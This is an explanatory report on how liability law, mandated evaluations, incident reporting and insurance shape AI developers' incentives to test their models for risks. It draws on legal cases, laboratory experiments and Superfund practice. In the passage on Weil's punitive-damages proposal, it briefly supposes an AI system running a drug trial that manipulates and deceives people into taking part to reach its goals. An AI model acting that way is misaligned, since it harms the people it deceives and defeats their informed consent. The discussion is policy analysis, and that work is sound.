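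In another case, from 1962, a sailor fell overboard, and nobody noticed until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain did not turn back to search. A search was far from certain to save the sailor, but an appeals court made the shipping company pay full damages. Ramakrishnan observes that judges are often lenient about causation when the defendant has clearly been careless. Under strict liability they would have less evidence of carelessness, and might insist on firmer proof that the model caused the harm. He calls this speculative, but if it happened, victims would win less often, and the developer might no longer expect to pay for the 30% of harm that makes testing worthwhile.

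Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, raises a different doubt about strict liability, which is meant to make companies use what they know about preventing harm or pay for not using it. Choi argues that if developers do not know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability is only a penalty, but accepts that people who think AI is not ready for release should still prefer it. Choi's argument seems too pessimistic about research. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out how to prevent it, which is why Baumann and Friehe's model sometimes favours strict liability in new activities.

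Choi prefers negligence, and suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. Experts would have to explain developers' usual methods in court, which would make those methods more public. A developer could follow a minority school of thought without being considered careless, but would be considered careless if it did something that practically no expert would defend.

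Choi's standard would do little to encourage new tests, because a developer that skipped a test nobody runs would still be following industry custom. Under ordinary negligence, by contrast, a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless. Choi's standard would work better once developers had agreed on a good set of tests and the main problem was the few who skipped them.

### When the harm is larger than the company

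Strict liability is also weaker when a company cannot pay. Go back to the $2 million test and the $5 million fix, and assume that victims can trace all the harm but the company is worth less than the $100 million it might owe. Under strict liability it tests only if its assets exceed $30 million. Under negligence that treats skipping the test as a fault, it tests if they exceed $24 million. The difference arises because testing protects the company completely under negligence, while under strict liability the company could still go bankrupt over a hazard that the test missed. (These figures ignore the small effect of paying for the test on the assets themselves.)

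The gap between the thresholds is wider when the test is less reliable. If the test found only half of all hazards, the thresholds would be $45 million under strict liability and $22.5 million under negligence. Both thresholds also rise when less of the harm is traced. With the original test and half the harm traced, a company worth $50 million would test under negligence but not under strict liability.

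The largest developers are worth far more than this, but they might also do far more harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the riskier, more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the riskier release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

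Even a modest chance of persuading the jury could affect which release the developer chooses. If the developer were worth $500 billion and the safer release raised its chance of winning in court from zero to 20%, its expected loss would fall from $5 billion to $4 billion. It would choose the safer release unless the riskier one earned at least $1 billion more. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could tell its managers that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy, but that they couldn't make this argument under strict liability.

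But negligence does not go as far as Ramakrishnan suggests. In another of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes. The first columns of the table show each programme's costs and effects, and the other columns show what each choice would cost on average, in millions of dollars, assuming that courts enforce the standard perfectly.

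| Safety programme | Price | Risk of disaster | Developer's cost: strict liability | Developer's cost: negligence, advanced programme required | Developer's cost: negligence, comprehensive programme required | Total cost, including all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 | 1,050 |
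| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic programme. Negligence does better if courts require the advanced programme, because the developer then adopts it. If courts require the comprehensive programme, which is best for society as a whole, the developer goes back to the basic one. It will not spend $200 million to avoid a 2% chance of losing $5 billion, which is an average loss of only $100 million.

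Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot prevent disasters of this size, and would use punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The developer could pay for those injuries. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goals, and a more capable system might do so on a far larger scale. Weil would make the developer pay for that risk as well.

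The proposal depends on near misses being much more common than disasters. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every disaster, courts could deter harm of up to 1,000 times what a company can insure against. If the developer in the table could pay no more than its $5 billion each time, deterring a $200 billion disaster would require at least 40 near misses for every disaster. Weil concedes that ten would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. Courts would also have to estimate how likely a disaster had been, and any internal test that helped them do so would cost the developer a lot in damages.

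### Strict liability and negligence in the laboratory

In two laboratory experiments, both strict liability and negligence made people more careful than no liability did, but neither experiment found a robust difference between the two rules. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) reports an experiment with 192 students recruited in Jena, Germany. The students earned their stakes by adding up numbers, and the two who did worst in each session went home. The rest played the role of someone who might cause harm, each with 40 units of play money exchangeable for euros.

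In each of five rounds, a student had a 5% chance of causing an accident that would wipe out another student's money. Paying one unit cut that chance to 1%. Under strict liability, a student who caused an accident had to compensate the victim as far as they could, while under negligence they had to do so only if they had not paid for safety in that round. The students then played another five rounds.

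| Rule | Share of decisions in which students paid for safety |
|---|---|
| No liability | 52% |
| Strict liability | 67% |
| Negligence | 71% |

Both rules did significantly better than no liability, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. A purely selfish, risk-neutral student would always have paid for safety under either rule and never without liability. Some students may have paid without liability because they cared about the victims. Under every rule, students who said they liked taking risks were less likely to pay.

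In half the sessions the victim had 50 units to lose, more than the injurer could repay, but this made no significant difference under either rule. Using the same calculation as for the $30 million and $24 million thresholds above, Angelova and colleagues put the threshold at which an injurer should pay for safety at 25 units under strict liability and 20 under negligence. The students always had at least 35 units, so the theory predicted no difference, and the result does not show that bankruptcy is harmless.

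In *Laws and Norms* (2017), Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet had 196 people in Québec and Strasbourg play a game in changing groups of four. Each player could earn 6 units harmlessly, or take 4 units from each of the other three and earn 14, 16, 20 or 22 units, set at random. The harmful choice did more harm than good when it paid 14 or 16, because the player gained at most 10 extra units and the others lost 12 in total.

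Some groups played without any law, some under strict liability, and some under a negligence rule that required compensation only when the harm exceeded the gain. Courts in the game caught either every harmful choice or only half of them. When they caught half, a selfish player would still have made the harmful choice, but about half of the players chose not to when the harm exceeded the gain.

The researchers estimated that players gave other people's uncompensated losses 28% as much weight as their own gains when there was no law, 37% under negligence and 50% under strict liability. So strict liability seemed to make people more considerate as well as more afraid of paying. But after the researchers accounted for differences between individuals and earlier events in the game, the estimates were 53% for negligence and 57% for strict liability, and the gap was no longer significant.

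Players under strict liability also made the harmful choice less often when it would have done more good than harm. That fits Ramakrishnan's worry about useful answers, although here the players gave up their own profits by avoiding the harmful choice.

Neither experiment let people buy information about risk, and neither included a rule that made people pay only for harm they knew about. Angelova and colleagues told the students the exact chance of an accident, and in Deffains and colleagues' game, everyone knew that the harmful choice would cost each of the others 4 units. The experiments therefore measured whether people take precautions against a danger they already understand, a decision that an AI developer makes after testing.

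## Can liability be designed so that looking for risks is safer than not looking?

For many ordinary risks, liability can be designed this way, usually by making a company that didn't look pay more than one that looked and missed something. But each such rule needs someone who can tell a real search from one done for show, and American experience with contaminated land suggests that governments easily neglect this checking.

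### Deciding the case as if the developer had run the test

A legislature could keep a knowledge-based rule but extend it to what a developer should have known (constructive knowledge) and require testing, so that skipping a reasonable test would no longer protect the developer from liability.

If developers have a duty to test, a regulator or a court has to decide which tests satisfy it. Suppose a regulator requires developers to test with 10,000 standard questions about drug doses. The hospital's assistant passes, but it gets doses wrong when a nurse enters the patient's weight in pounds, a unit that none of the questions use. If the developer only has to run the required tests, it owes nothing for these errors, and it has more reason to train the model on similar questions than to look for other errors. If a court instead asks what a careful developer would have tried, the developer has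 a reason to test weights in pounds, but it can't be sure how much testing is enough.

American negligence law takes the open-ended approach. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court found it careless to run a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost very little compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards for managing AI risk may therefore already carry weight in court, even where few companies follow them.

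A list could serve as a minimum, with the open question added to it. Either way, a duty to test works best for dangers that people have already described, whether they involve misuse, such as malware, or failure, such as wrong doses. Deployers could have a narrower duty. A hospital, for example, could be required to try the assistant on its own records before nurses rely on it.

### When the model's behaviour is the evidence

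Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let a jury infer carelessness from what a model did. It adapts an old negligence rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under that rule, a passer-by hit by a barrel of flour falling from a warehouse window doesn't have to find out who dropped it.

Ramakrishnan suggests that, besides acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them, courts could count anything that violates a clear safety expectation held by the model's users or other people. A judge could apply a weaker version of the doctrine, telling jurors that they may find the developer careless without further evidence, or a stronger one, telling them that they must do so unless the developer proves it was careful.

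Invented odds can illustrate how this could reverse the incentive to stay ignorant. Suppose the overdose patient's damages would be $3 million. Under ordinary negligence, she has a 30% chance of winning against a developer that never tested, because it has no test files she can use as evidence. She has a 40% chance against one that tested carefully, because her lawyers can criticise its long record. Testing adds $300,000 to the developer's expected damages. If the malfunction doctrine raised her chances to 80% against the untested developer and 50% against the careful one, testing would reduce expected damages by $900,000.

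The doctrine would also help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness. As Ramakrishnan points out, many of the people who understand these models used to work for the leading developers, and some may still own shares in them.

A developer could respond by training its model to avoid shocking behaviour while neglecting less obvious errors, such as plausible but wrong diagnoses, which no jury would call a malfunction. The developer could also blame the user for tricking the model. The doctrine therefore suits blatant failures better than misuse. A model that writes a worm on request is doing what its user asked, although the dental clinics could argue that the public expects it to refuse. The doctrine targets developers, and the hospital would still face an ordinary negligence claim.

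### Charging more for not having looked

Legislatures could also raise the damages for companies that failed to look. Ramakrishnan lists several versions:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit pays extra if it did not discover and disclose the harmful incident, or did not take reasonable steps to do so.
- It pays extra if it had not employed competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk periodically.
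- After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a developer that had employed no such outsiders are personally liable.
- After a catastrophe, the developer or its directors pay extra if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer used, and that precaution might have prevented the disaster.

A small surcharge on the damages owed by developers that did not test can be enough to make testing the less expensive choice. In the earlier example, where test records made harm easier to trace, a strictly liable developer expected to pay $4 million if it released its model untested and $4.2 million if it tested. Any surcharge above 5% would therefore lead it to test. A 25% surcharge, for example, would raise the expected payment without testing to $5 million.

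But the surcharge has to be much larger if victims can seldom trace the harm. If they could trace only 5% of it whether or not the developer tested, releasing the model untested would cost the developer $0.5 million on average and testing would cost $2.5 million. Damages for untested models would have to be more than five times the harm to make testing cheaper. A surcharge also does nothing under a pure actual-knowledge rule, because a developer that didn't know of the risk owes no damages to multiply. So extra damages suit failures better than anonymous misuse, and they have to be combined with strict liability or negligence.

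The effect of the first proposal depends on its wording. If the developer pays extra whenever it failed to discover an incident, the court doesn't have to judge its efforts, but a careful developer that missed something pays as much as one that never looked. If the developer pays extra only when it failed to take reasonable steps to look, a careful developer avoids the extra payment, but the court has to decide what was reasonable.

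The proposal about outside evaluators would reward companies for hiring them, but a company could game it by choosing lenient ones. The proposal about rivals' precautions would let a single cautious developer raise the standard for the whole industry. Developers could weaken it by keeping their precautions secret, which would prevent others from copying them.

Personal liability for directors addresses the problem of a company that can't pay, which larger damages could otherwise make worse. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that learns, years before trial, that it has caused a loss greater than its assets. With little left to lose, it may take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks all four ideas deserve consideration but doubts they could fully offset the incentives liability gives developers not to investigate.

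### How Superfund rewards buyers who look

American law on contaminated land has long combined strict liability with a reward for searching. Under the Superfund statute of 1980, the current owner of a polluted site can be liable for cleaning it up even if somebody else dumped the waste decades earlier. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2005) explains the two main ways a buyer can avoid this liability.

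In 1986 Congress protected "innocent" landowners, who had to show that they "did not know and had no reason to know" about the contamination when they bought. This required them to have made "all appropriate inquiries" before buying, so it rewarded buyers for looking, but only if they found nothing. In 2002 Congress added protection for "bona fide prospective purchasers", who must make the same inquiries. EPA (2019) confirms in its enforcement guidance that these buyers can find contamination, buy the land anyway and still be protected.

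Suppose a builder is considering buying the site of an old dry cleaner, which is worth $1 million more to the builder than the asking price. An inquiry finds solvent in the ground that would cost $5 million to remove. The 1986 defence doesn't protect a buyer who knows about the solvent, so the builder doesn't buy the site and the solvent stays in the ground. Under the 2002 defence, the builder can buy the site, spend perhaps $200,000 on removing leaking drums and fencing off the worst part, and leave the $5 million cleanup to the polluter or the public.

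The builder may have to pay toward a clean-up by EPA. If EPA can't recover its costs, it can claim a share of the property's value, up to those costs or the increase in value from the clean-up, whichever is less.

Congress changed the rule because people believed liability was discouraging investment in land with known or suspected contamination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Innocent Landowners" and "Prospective Purchasers" Under the Superfund Act*. Since 1989, the EPA had been willing to negotiate protection with individual buyers, but only in "very limited circumstances".

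### What does a land buyer have to search?

A qualified environmental professional has to carry out or supervise the inquiry, which covers:

- interviews with past and present owners, operators and occupants
- historical sources on how people used the land
- federal, state, tribal and local government records
- a visual inspection of the property and its neighbours

The inquiry must also cover any official claims on the property for earlier clean-ups, any specialist knowledge the buyer has, what is commonly known locally, and whether the price is suspiciously low for clean land. The professional then writes a report giving an opinion on contamination and identifying any important gaps in the evidence. The inquiry does not have to include drilling for soil samples. Someone buying a home needs only an inspection and a title search, provided neither gives any reason to look further.

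A buyer who has looked for contamination must also take reasonable steps to stop leaks, cooperate with the clean-up and obey restrictions on the land's use to stay protected. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that Ashley, a company that had bought contaminated land in Charleston, was not protected because it had not taken appropriate care of the hazardous substances after the purchase. Taft's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchaser Defense Rejected by Fourth Circuit* (2013) presents the decision as a warning to buyers whose inquiries were adequate. A buyer had to meet eight conditions, and according to an article on the legal site JD Supra, failing any one of them means losing the protection.

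### A quarter of a million reports a year

Buyers and lenders now order these assessments routinely. LightBox's *CRE Market Snapshot Q4 2024* (2025) estimates that consultants completed 54,286 in the last quarter of 2024. The average over five years was 67,278 a quarter, or about 269,000 a year. (LightBox sells property data, and the figures come from its own model.)

The legal protection doesn't explain all of this. Banks want to know whether land they lend against is contaminated, whatever legal rules apply to buyers. The number of assessments also rises and falls with the property market. LightBox's *Phase I Activity Sets the Tone for 2026* (2026) reports that the company's index of activity rose from 79.3 in the last quarter of 2024 to 93.6 in the last quarter of 2025, and attributes the rise to a recovering market. Comparing purchases just before and just after Congress introduced each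 defence would better measure its effect.

The quality of the inquiries is more worrying. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Must Implement Controls to Ensure Proper Investigations Are Conducted* (2011) examined 35 reports from inquiries funded by EPA grants and found that none contained everything the rules required. Nine lacked the professional's signature, seven did not mention gaps in the evidence, and 33 departed from the standard wording for the conclusion. EPA relied on the professionals to certify their own work, and a manager told the inspectors that "as a general rule, nobody" at the agency read the reports.

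Some of these faults were trivial, such as writing "we" when one person had signed. EPA also objected that its rule did not prescribe the wording of the conclusion, which came from an industry standard that the consultants chose to follow. The inspectors checked paperwork, so they did not show that anyone had missed contamination. The 35 reports came from only eight grants, and a private buyer risking its own money has more reason to read its report than a town spending a federal grant. Still, leaving a report unsigned is a serious failure because the system relies on the signature.

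EPA now requires grant recipients to sign a checklist and submit it with each report, according to its 2025 fact sheet. The checklist should catch missing signatures, but a consultant can tick every box and still overlook a buried tank.

Environmental assessments handle new hazards less consistently than old ones. In 2024 EPA designated two of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS as hazardous substances. Phillips (2026), an environmental lawyer, reports in the short article *Common Phase I Issues* that assessments now vary widely in how they treat these chemicals, and that some do not mention them at all. A consultant quoted by LightBox complained that "there is no standard of care yet". AI testing is likely to have the same problem with every new ability, and new abilities arrive much faster than new chemicals.

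### Is an AI developer more like the buyer or the polluter?

The Superfund defence is open to the buyer, who did not put the solvent in the ground, but not to the company that did. The buyer's closest match in AI is a deployer, such as a hospital. The hospital could earn protection by reading the developer's test results, checking public incident lists, trying the assistant on its own records and having pharmacists check doses afterwards. If a hidden defect then hurt a patient, the developer would still have to pay.

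Giving developers the same defence would be harder to justify. If a careful developer owed nothing for hazards it had missed, the patient might have nobody to sue, because there is no earlier owner to hold liable. The 2002 reform is still a useful model for developers in one respect, because a buyer does not lose its protection by finding a problem. A rule for AI could similarly reduce penalties for a developer that finds a hazard and deals with it, instead of rewarding only developers whose tests find no hazards.

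### A discount for people who searched

In patent and copyright law, Goold would excuse careful searchers from liability altogether. Ard (2019), in *More Property Rules than Property?*, suggests a milder "reasonable search defense". A company that had searched properly and infringed by accident would not face punitive damages or a court order to stop, but would still have to compensate the owner.

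Ard points out that even an exhaustive patent search is no defence today, and that sometimes a search cannot find the relevant patent. Until 2001 the American patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent, and it still keeps them secret for 18 months. When Research in Motion began raising money for the BlackBerry, the application for a patent that later nearly closed the company down was still confidential. Ard notes that courts treat accidental trespass on land more leniently. If a builder's wall strays a few inches over the boundary, a court may let the builder pay for the strip instead of tearing down the wall.

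Applied to AI, Ard's idea would make a careful developer pay the overdose patient her $3 million but protect it from punitive damages. Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime would similarly reduce a company's penalties while still making it pay for the harm. The developer would then want to show the court its test report, as evidence that it had been careful.

The discount would do little in a state where punitive damages are rare, because there would be little penalty to remove. A company could also abuse it by commissioning a search that looks thorough but is in the wrong place, as Pentalpha did when it hired a lawyer to look for patents without telling him whose fryer it had copied. Courts should therefore ask what the searchers knew about the product. The defence suits both developers and deployers, for failure as well as misuse, as long as there is an agreed way to search.

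### Looking without losing protection

The European Union's Digital Services Act protects online services from liability for users' illegal material under conditions similar to those in section 512. Under Article 7, a service does not lose this protection solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material, provided it does so diligently and in good faith. A video site can therefore scan its uploads without the scanning itself counting as proof that it controls them.

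However, Article 7 does not excuse the site from quickly removing what it finds. In the earlier example of harmful users, a company liable only for what it knew saved $4 million by not looking. A clause like Article 7 would remove an extra penalty for looking, but the company would still save that money.

It is also hard to tell whether Article 7 has increased monitoring. The largest platforms, such as YouTube with Content ID, were scanning uploads long before the act, and the act gave them other new duties at the same time.

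A similar clause could help companies that host AI models and want to watch for misuse. It would stop courts from treating a company's monitoring as a promise to protect everyone from every user. The clause should not excuse a company that had flagged a dangerous person and done nothing, which is what British Columbia accuses OpenAI of. It would do little about failures before release, when there are no users to monitor.

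### Reports that plaintiffs can't use

American aviation law goes further by barring plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, including their conclusions, as evidence in suits for damages. Crash victims can still build a case from the facts the Board's investigators gathered, such as the position of a switch or the length of a skid mark, and they can hire their own experts.

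A separate programme covers mistakes that did not end in an accident. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude can report it to NASA within ten days. The aviation regulator will then generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided the mistake was not deliberate or criminal. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons.

Protection of this kind seems to increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and stopped the authorities from punishing people for what they reported. Reports to Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year of the new system. Flying did not become 65 times more dangerous in that year, so most of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously have kept quiet about or not thought worth reporting. But the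 same law also made it an offence not to report, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the protection.

The Danish controllers were individuals who feared punishment for their own mistakes. A company with billions of dollars at stake in lawsuits over its product may need more persuading to report problems, and it would still worry about its reputation. The controllers may be more comparable to a developer's engineers, who could report a near miss to a government body without their managers' approval.

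A developer could abuse the protection by putting every damaging document into a safety report and refusing to hand them over. To prevent this, the law would have to protect the report's analysis but not the logs, test results or model behind it. But a plaintiff who can get the test results has most of what she needs, so the developer would still have some reason not to run the test. Protected reporting is most useful for failures and near misses that nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about.

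### Making developers test whether they want to or not

A government can also require developers to test their models for risks. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. American state laws rely more on disclosure.

| Law | What the largest developers must do |
|---|---|
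| EU AI Act | Evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Submit to annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

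Required evaluations, incident reports and audits each fill a gap that liability leaves. Requiring evaluations produces results even when a developer would prefer not to have them, and it makes rivals pay for tests too. Incident reports can warn other companies about a danger years before a court decides who was at fault. An audit gives someone a reason to compare what a developer promised with what it did.

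These duties also have gaps. In California a developer writes its own framework, so it can comply by promising little. The 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it, and a developer that doesn't monitor its users will discover fewer incidents. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to come with a duty to look for them, or it gives developers another reason not to look.

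California's framework rules also cover only catastrophic risks, defined by the statute as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The $4 million worm and the hospital overdose fall far below those thresholds. Required evaluation is therefore most useful for disasters that would bankrupt a developer, where liability is weakest. Preventing ordinary injuries still depends mainly on lawsuits.

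Compulsory safety work can turn into box-ticking. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. They also cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, who said that good records of how a nuclear operator manages its risks can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. The interviews are encouraging for developers that keep honest records, but they show what professionals expect rather than how many cases such records have helped win.

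The EPA reports suggest that regulators who demand evaluations should read some of them in full and repeat a few of the tests without warning. If a regulator repeated one evaluation in 20, a developer that faked its results would have a 5% chance of being caught each time and about a 40% chance of being caught at least once in ten evaluations.

### What can an insurer check?

Insurers can charge careful developers less, which rewards testing before anyone gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists their other tools. Insurers can make a company pay the first part of any loss, monitor its behaviour, refuse cover if it lacks certain safeguards, and reject its claims if it broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules.

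An insurer can easily check whether a developer ran a specific test, who ran it and whether the company keeps logs. It can also compare claims from many customers, which no single hospital can do. Insurance should therefore help with frequent, moderate losses such as dosing errors, and it suits deployers as well as developers.

It is much harder to check whether the developer has looked for the right hazards. Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out a premium. The developer may replace the model twice during a one-year policy. The developer also knows more about its own weak points than the insurer does.

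Insurers also have reasons not to look for risks. According to the same article, critics have documented insurers that charged too little to win customers, and some that encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability. Insurers can also refuse to cover a risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding injuries caused by generative AI from general business policies, and a company without cover gets no discount for testing.

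The article's author, Cristian Trout, nevertheless sees the most potential in insurance against catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers do little to punish companies for such risks in advance. Trout would make the leading developers buy this cover, preferably from a specialised mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If one developer caused a disaster, the others would help to pay for it, so each would want the mutual to inspect its rivals thoroughly. Trout would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it owns by itself, since that insurer would have little reason to ask its owner awkward questions. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.)
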